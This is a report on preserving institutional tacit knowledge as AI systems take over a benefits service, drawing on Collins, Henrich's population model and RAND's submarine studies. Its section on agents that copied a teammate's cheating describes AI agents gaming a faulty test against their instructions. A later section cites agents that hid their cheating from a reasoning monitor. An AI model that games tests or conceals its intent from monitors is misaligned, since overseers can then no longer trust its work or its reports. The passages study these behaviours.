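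The evidence for the five movements is one company's history, taken largely from press reports and patents, with no measure of how much the chefs learned. Whether the system has "tacit knowledge" depends on the definition. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense of implicit rules that causally affect a system's behaviour. A model could meet that definition without any of the social understanding that interests Collins.

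### Has the technology overtaken Collins?

In 2010 Collins saw no foreseeable way to build a machine with collective tacit knowledge. Part of that judgement has proved wrong, because language models now converse fluently without the impossibly long list of exchanges he imagined. Even the early customer-support tool seems to have captured something about manners, since customers became more polite and were less likely to ask for a manager after workers got access to it.

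Collins has revised his argument as AI has changed. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), he argued in 1990 that expert systems could not hold knowledge embedded in social practice. In 2018 he argued that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, was good at recognising patterns from precedents but did not acquire social understanding. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Collins and Thorne accept that neural networks come much closer than earlier AI to being part of human society. Their main objection is that models learn from writing, whereas experts form many of their judgements in conversation. When Collins sent physicists a competently written paper attacking their method of detecting gravitational waves, they decided not to pursue it, partly because of its style and because they had never heard of the author or the journal.

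In a separate experiment, Collins, Grote and colleagues set up models to give priority to fringe physics papers and showed how easily such papers could influence the models' answers (*Large language models eroding science understanding*, 2026). This is better evidence that an owner can steer a model than that the model would have trusted those papers without that setup.

In April 2025, Collins and Thorne also gave 20 models a changed version of a familiar puzzle. In the usual version, a game-show contestant picks one of three boxes, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant should switch to the remaining box to improve the odds of winning a car. In the new version, the players had survived an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended switching, whereas the ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. Collins and Thorne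 expected models to catch up once people had written about the new puzzle, and concluded that models seem to get cleverer only because what people write gets cleverer.

This was a small test of models that are now old, and its conclusion is too broad. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, for which nobody had written down a solution. Collins and Thorne accept that machines can contribute to fields where everyone agrees on the methods, and mathematics may be such a field. Success in mathematics doesn't show that a model can detect a change in a community's standards before anyone has written about it.

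More importantly, they concede that a model that could follow speech might join a community of physicists and pick up understanding from their conversations, as Collins did. It would also need something like a physicist's general training. This differs greatly from Collins's position in 2010, because it treats what looked impossible as a problem of engineering and access.

His point about staying up to date has held up better. A model trained on last year's writing falls behind unless it keeps learning from people who still take part in the practice. In a service that AI systems had run for ten years, the systems themselves would make most of the new decisions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noticed an early form of this risk among the best support workers, who increasingly followed the tool's suggestions. This could leave fewer original answers for later versions to learn from, although the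 tool had not yet become worse.

### Agents that copied a teammate's cheating

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested more directly whether AI systems adopt a group's habits. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 AI agents, each a separate session of a model. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could fail that test or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to produce the wrong answer for that test, which its instructions forbade.

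Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work, which labelled programs that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents that then saw them cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents without any labels, in which 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

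These results are some evidence against Collins. One explanation is that the agents broke a written rule because their group appeared to accept cheating, which in people we would call picking up a norm. Another is that every honest program failed, and the agents found a method in the record that worked. Vaid considers both explanations, but it is hard to explain by approval alone why agents copied cheats that had been rejected.

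The influence was also short-lived. The models had fixed weights, so nothing that happened in a team changed what they had learned in training. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39 percent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

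So some machines can pick up a local habit from a written record almost at once, which is unexpected on Collins's earlier view. But the agents treated a pass from a faulty test as if it were the group's approval, and telling the two apart is part of what Collins means by collective knowledge. Many human newcomers might make the same mistake. If a ministry's old files contain bad decisions that the service accepted at the time, an AI system that reads them may also repeat those decisions, even where the rules forbid it.

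### When nobody trusts the system

How much a ministry can learn from its AI systems depends on why it is giving them up. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the systems' records and explanations may be excellent teaching material. But if the ministry no longer trusts the systems, the same material is not independent evidence of how officials should do the work.

Suppose a system decides 5 percent of claims wrongly, and a recruit trained by good human teachers also gets 5 percent wrong, but the recruit's mistakes are unrelated to the system's. Both would be wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of claims, or one in 400. If the recruit had instead learned to decide exactly as the system did, both would be wrong on one claim in 20, and the ministry might take their agreement as confirmation that those decisions were right.

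Asking the system to explain itself would not solve the problem. Vaid notes that a model's written reasoning can omit the actual causes of its behaviour and describes research in which the reasoning was actively misleading. In 2025 Baker and colleagues trained coding agents with a reward that depended partly on a monitor that read their reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intent. In 2026 Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that concealment can also arise when training penalises only a model's final actions, and that it can carry over to new tasks. These were training experiments, and a benefits system might never behave this way, but a ministry that already doubted its system could not settle those doubts by asking it.

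A second AI system might not provide an independent opinion either. It is easy to transfer what one system has learned to another, so the second system's developers may have copied it from the first or used the first to train it. Even models that different companies built separately may have learned the same mistakes from similar writing.

Other sources would be more trustworthy, including files that officials closed before the AI systems arrived, judges' written rulings, and any recordings departing staff left in their own words. The system's summaries of those recordings would be less reliable, as would any case file for which the system had chosen what evidence to request. A ministry would therefore need to keep the originals where the system could not alter them.

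The cadre's members may not be independent either, if years of reading the system's decisions have led them to judge claims as it does. To check, they could decide some of the old files again without looking at the outcomes, then compare their answers with what human officials originally decided.

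## How many people would have to be kept, and in what form?

A ministry that wanted a human reserve would have to decide how many officials to keep, however good its records and software were. The invented benefits service kept 12 of its 400 staff, but that number was arbitrary and would soon change.

### Twelve people after ten years

Suppose that each of the 12 comes from a different specialism, that 8 percent of the cadre leave each year, and that the ministry replaces nobody. The rate is an assumption, and a cadre close to retirement would shrink faster. The expected number left after ten years is

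12 × 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 5.2

About five officials would remain, covering five of the 40 specialisms. The ministry would have to start with 28 to have 12 left at the end without hiring. It could instead hire about one person a year, if the older officials had time and real claims to train each recruit with.

Working relationships would disappear faster than people. Each official has a 43 percent chance of still being there after ten years, so two particular officials have a 19 percent chance of both being there. The cadre would go from covering 66 of the 780 possible pairings of specialisms to ten.

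Most specialisms had little to do with each other, so 780 is an upper limit on the number of two-way links that mattered. If each specialism worked closely with four others, there were 80 such links (40 × 4 / 2). A ministry that chose 12 specialisms at random would keep about seven of these links on average. If it chose 12 that worked mainly with one another, it could keep up to 24. A random choice would need about 22 specialisms to keep that many.

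Pairings also leave out arrangements among three or more people, such as the compromise that an assessor, an investigator and a court specialist reached over the roofer's claim. Twelve specialisms can form 220 of the 9,880 possible groups of three, or about 2 percent.

### Skill loss in small populations

The number of people may matter even for skills that one person can hold alone. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modeled this to explain why the people of Tasmania had lost some of their ancestors' technology.

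Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004) recounts in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that by the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years or so. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period. Henrich suggests that the island had too few people to maintain its hardest skills, but enough to maintain the simpler ones.

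In his model, all the learners in a new generation try to copy the most skilled person they know. Most of them do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. The average skill changes in each generation by

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The terms mean the following:

- **Δz̄** is the change in average skill, where z could measure, for example, how straight someone can make an arrow.
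- **α** is how far the most likely result of copying falls below the skill of the person copied. It is large for skills that are hard to learn.
- **β** is how widely learners' results vary.
- **N** is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
- **0.577** is Euler's constant, rounded. It comes from the lopsided probability curve that Henrich uses, in which unusually good results pull the average above the most likely result.

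In the formula, the best of N people is, on average, β ln N above the group's mean, and those who copy that person end up, on average, α − 0.577β below him or her. If the second distance is larger, the group gets worse. A bigger group is likely to have a better best member, so it can lose more in copying without getting worse.

Average skill stays the same when N equals

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

so the break-even size depends only on the ratio of α to β. A fairly simple skill with a ratio of 3 needs about 11 people, while a harder one with a ratio of 6 needs about 227. Twelve people could just keep the simple skill but would gradually lose the hard one. Once the cadre had shrunk to five, it would start to lose the simple skill too.

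Every skill in this model belongs to an individual, yet the population can still lose a hard skill, so the model isn't evidence that groups hold know-how collectively. It does suggest that a cadre of retained experts could fail to preserve an institution's know-how even if its members brought all their own knowledge with them.

### Do larger groups keep harder skills?

Psychologists and biologists have tested this idea with small groups in laboratories. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes an experiment published in 2013 in which Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students saw how to make a virtual arrowhead and a more complicated virtual fishing net, then had 15 rounds to make and improve them. The groups of 8 and 16 made the best tools.

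Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that the answer depends on the level of analysis. A large group may produce the best tool even if its average member does no better than those in smaller groups. A ministry would have reason to care about both its best and its average performance, because recruits could learn from its best official but officials of average ability would decide most claims.

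In *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014) varied how many people each learner could learn from. Their experiments ran for ten laboratory generations, each learning from the one before. In the first experiment, beginners used image-editing software. Their skill improved over the generations when each learner could learn from five people, but not when each could learn from only one. The second experiment began with people trained to tie complicated knots. Later generations lost the skill in both conditions, but they lost it faster when each learner had only one person to copy.

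The knot task is closer to a cadre's situation, because the skill already exists and the question is how fast it disappears. But chains with five teachers also had five learners in each generation, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of more teachers from the benefit of more learners. Laboratory societies also may not resemble real ones closely enough, according to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review of such research.

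In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object that Henrich's result depends on whom people copy. In simulations, population size had no effect on skill when learners copied the most common way of doing something or only their own parent. When learners copied people at random, population size mattered only within a certain range. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents, so Vaesen and colleagues doubt that Henrich's model explains what happened in Tasmania. They also think its predictions conflict with archaeological evidence.

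Henrich anticipated part of this objection. If learners copy their parents some of the time and the most skilled person the rest of the time, skills change more slowly but the break-even size stays the same. His answer does not cover cases where people never look for the most skilled person to copy.

Vaesen and colleagues add that people can make up for the loss of gifted teachers by practising more. They also question Henrich's definition of a complex skill as one that is hard to copy. Other researchers have found that if a complex skill is instead one with many parts that depend on one another, as the jobs in a benefits service do, population size matters only in some conditions.

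### What the formula leaves out of an office

An office trainee usually learns from whoever her manager assigns, who may not be the best official available. This is closer to copying a parent than to copying the best person in the population. A service would gain little from having 12 assessors instead of two if each recruit learned from only one of them.

The appropriate value of N is also smaller than the old service's total of 400 staff suggests, because each specialism had only about ten people. By Henrich's formula, ten people could not have kept a skill with a ratio of 6, and would have fallen just short of keeping one with a ratio of 3. Yet small offices do keep difficult skills for decades. Manuals and formal training presumably make copying more accurate, and judges and doctors correct mistakes that learners would otherwise pass on. The formula omits this outside correction, and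 a service that AI systems had taken over might lose it.

If only one of the 12 scattered experts had a skill, N for that skill would be 1. Since ln 1 is zero, the formula predicts decline for any skill with a ratio above 0.577, which includes almost any skill worth keeping an expert for. If the ministry hired no recruits, there would be no next generation to learn from the experts. They might forget some of their skills through lack of practice, which the formula does not cover, and would eventually retire without passing on the rest.

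Nobody has measured α and β for an office skill, and Henrich still hoped archaeologists would estimate them for tools, so the thresholds of 11 and 227 people are illustrations. A more practical lesson from the knot experiment is to let each recruit watch several experienced people.

### How many submarine designers to keep

*The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base* (2005), a study by the research institute RAND for the British Ministry of Defence, tried to estimate how large a core of people would be needed to preserve a rarely used skill. Barrow, the only shipyard that designed the country's nuclear submarines, was running out of design work. The previous gap between new classes had lasted longer than usual, and some people blamed it for delays and extra costs on the Astute class, although RAND thought it was too early to separate the gap's effect from other causes.

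RAND recommended a permanent core of about 200 designers, engineers and draughtsmen. It estimated that designing a new class of missile submarine would take 15 years and occupy about 750 people at its peak. The core would supply skills that other shipbuilders did not need, such as radiation shielding. More designers would join from other ship programmes, and the shipyard would recruit the rest from outside. Some specialties needed only a few people in the core, while marine engineering and systems engineering needed about two dozen each. Every specialty would have a mix of senior and junior staff. The people who lead a design take 10 to 15 years to develop, so the shipyard could not wait for an order before training them.

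These numbers come from records of past programmes and interviews with people who had worked on earlier submarines or at British and American shipyards. The interviewees knew the work well, but the shipyards stood to benefit from a high estimate.

The submarine design core was 27 percent of the peak team. The same share of the benefits service would be 107 people, but it kept 12, or 3 percent. Benefits work may be easier to relearn than submarine design, and a ministry might be able to recruit from private insurers, so 107 is not a target. Still, the comparison suggests that planners who expected to need a skill again would consider 3 percent very low.

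RAND put the cost of the core at about £15 million a year, or £75,000 a person, and worried about how to keep it usefully occupied. Upgrading existing submarines would keep the electronics specialists busy but would rarely involve changing the shape of the hull. Designing submarines that nobody would build might occupy 25 to 50 people, but they would never find out from construction or trials whether their designs worked. RAND concluded that even a combination of such projects could not adequately sustain the core. Benefits officials practising on old files would similarly get no feedback from claimants' appeals.

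In *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007) estimated the cheapest number of people to keep at each of the two American submarine yards. Their baseline estimates were about 800 at Electric Boat and 1,050 at Newport News, including people still busy with existing work. Keeping them would cost less than letting the workforce shrink and rebuilding it later. Different assumptions about workload and timing could change the estimates by a few hundred people.

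But their first recommendation was that the navy seriously consider starting the next design early and spreading it over 20 years instead of 15. This would avoid most of the gap without requiring the yards to pay more people than the work needed. A benefits ministry could similarly continue to have people handle a steady share of ordinary claims, instead of paying experts to wait for a failure.

### A protocol that scores one role at a time

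A ministry also has to decide which jobs to keep. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a protocol for such decisions, developed at an AI laboratory belonging to the bank Santander. An analyst applies its five tests, or gates, to one role at a time.

Automation must first bring a net benefit of at least 15 percent. The analyst then scores the role from 0 to 1 on the risk of losing tacit knowledge, the loss of resilience, exposure to regulation and the loss of trust. If the score for tacit knowledge or resilience is 0.70 or more, the human role is kept. If regulation scores that high, AI does the work under human supervision, and if trust does, AI assists a person who makes the decisions. When all four scores are below 0.70, the role still gets human supervision if their weighted average is at least 0.60.

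The score for tacit knowledge is

TKE = 0.4 × (1 − κ) + 0.3 × IR + 0.3 × CM

where κ is how far people could write the job down, IR is how hard the knowledge would be to replace, and CM is how much damage mistakes would do. Suppose that an assessor's job needs a lot of judgement, has good documentation, and involves exceptions in 30 percent of cases. It takes a year's training and five years' experience, mistakes are serious, and three other tasks depend on it. By the protocol's formulas the job scores about 0.51, so it clears the knowledge gate.

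The protocol does not handle group-held know-how well. One of its questions is whether the knowledge is concentrated in a few people, and a "no" lowers the risk score. This makes sense when many people each have the knowledge in full, since the organisation can lose one of them without losing the knowledge. But the threshold for referring claims to the fraud team was held jointly by many assessors and investigators. An analyst would probably record it as widely spread, which would move the assessor's score slightly in the wrong direction, lowering it by about 0.03.

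Another question in the protocol covers the tasks that depend on the role. Counting the fraud team's work under it would add about 0.03 to the score, so the protocol can account for one job feeding another. But it has no question about skills that two jobs produce together. The assessor's and investigator's jobs could each clear every gate, and the ministry could automate both without anyone considering the threshold.

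The number of people in a role affects the score only through trust, as part of a measure of the harm to labour and morale. No gate concerns how many people are needed to keep a skill going, so a ministry could follow the protocol, decide to preserve the assessor's role, and keep only one assessor.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues do check whole processes, and issue a warning if automated tasks make up at least 80 percent of a process's working time. But the warning does not apply if regulation requires human involvement in at least one of the tasks, because they regard this as a point from which the organisation could recover. Suppose AI systems did 98 percent of the work on claims, and the remaining 2 percent was an official approving refusals, as the law required. There would be no warning, although someone who only approved refusals could not take over intake or fraud investigation.

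The protocol is also at an early stage. Its weights reflect a consensus among the laboratory's own experts, and its designers have no validation results yet and have not calibrated it for public administration. They allow organisations to add questions. A ministry could score whole units as well as single roles, and ask how much each person's work suffers when her usual partners are away.

### Four ways to employ 12 people

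The table compares four very different cadres that the same 12 posts could support, again assuming that 8 percent of staff leave each year and nobody replaces them.

| Form | Specialisms at first | Specialisms after ten years | Main cost besides salaries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered experts | 12 | About 5 | Little | Each expert works without close colleagues |
| One profession | 1 | 1 | Real claims to practise on | Nobody to do the other parts of a claim |
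| Complete small unit | 6 | About 4 | Slower decisions for some claimants | 34 specialisms missing |
| Officials posted abroad | Up to 12, under foreign rules | Depends on the host | Travel and the host's supervision | The host may automate too |

Scattered experts cover the widest range of work and disturb the automated service least. They would be useful for answering questions, such as what a particular hospital means by "stable", but a good archive might answer many of these more cheaply. Recruits would have only one person to learn from in each specialism, and the specialism could be lost if that person resigned.

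Twelve assessors, by contrast, could correct one another and give recruits several people to copy. The ministry would almost certainly still have an assessor after ten years. But the twelve could not investigate fraud or defend a decision in court, and RAND spread its core across more than a dozen specialties partly because a submarine needs all of them. Keeping one profession makes most sense if its skill is scarce and the ministry could easily hire everyone else.

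A complete small unit might have two people each from intake, medical assessment, fraud, appeals, court work and contact with charities. They would decide real claims from start to finish without first seeing how the AI system would decide them. At the old pace, they could handle about 3 percent of all claims. The ministry should choose those claims at random, because a unit that received only difficult claims would lose its sense of what an ordinary one looks like.

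The unit's decisions would also provide a check on the AI system. If the service received 100,000 claims a year, the unit would decide about 3,000. An illness that accounted for 2 percent of claims would appear in about 60 of them. That would be enough to reveal a large difference in refusal rates between the unit and the system, but not a small one.

The main disadvantage is to claimants whose claims go to the unit. They would probably wait longer, and if the AI system was more accurate, they would be more likely to get a wrong decision. The ministry could reduce the harm by running each claim through the system afterwards and having a second official review any disagreement. It would still have to explain why two people with the same illness had gone through different procedures.

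The unit would also be fragile. If it started with two people in each of six specialisms, people left independently and the ministry hired nobody, the chance that all six specialisms still had somebody after ten years would be only about 10 percent. Hiring one well-chosen recruit a year would largely prevent the loss of a specialism and keep the older officials in practice as teachers.

The fourth possibility is to rely on another jurisdiction where people still do the work. RAND considered several versions of this for Britain's submarines, with the United States as the partner. At one extreme, Britain would buy finished designs but would still need engineers to look after the submarines. The two countries could also divide the specialties between them, which would save money but make it very hard for either to work alone again. RAND preferred that each country keep a few people in every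 specialty and a full staff in the critical ones. This takes more people but is the easiest arrangement to reverse.

A benefits ministry could send its 12 officials to work in another country, or in another state of a federation. There they would work among hundreds of practitioners and have far more people to learn from than in a cadre of 12 at home. But they would be applying another jurisdiction's law, and would gradually lose touch with the doctors and judges at home. Both governments would also need to agree on access to confidential medical records.

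Like Britain's recruitment of trade negotiators from abroad, the arrangement works only while other governments keep using people. It also depends on timing. RAND noted that Britain and the United States were at the same stage in their submarine programmes, so neither had enough new design work to sustain the other's core.

For a ministry that could afford only 12 posts, the complete unit seems the best choice. Its members would keep receiving appeals, complaints and returned files, which the other domestic forms would largely lack. The evidence for choosing the unit is indirect. For example, financial analysts who changed banks with teammates kept up their performance. The unit would also preserve only a small service for common claims. Keeping two people in each of the 40 specialisms would take 80 officials, a fifth of the ministry's former staff.
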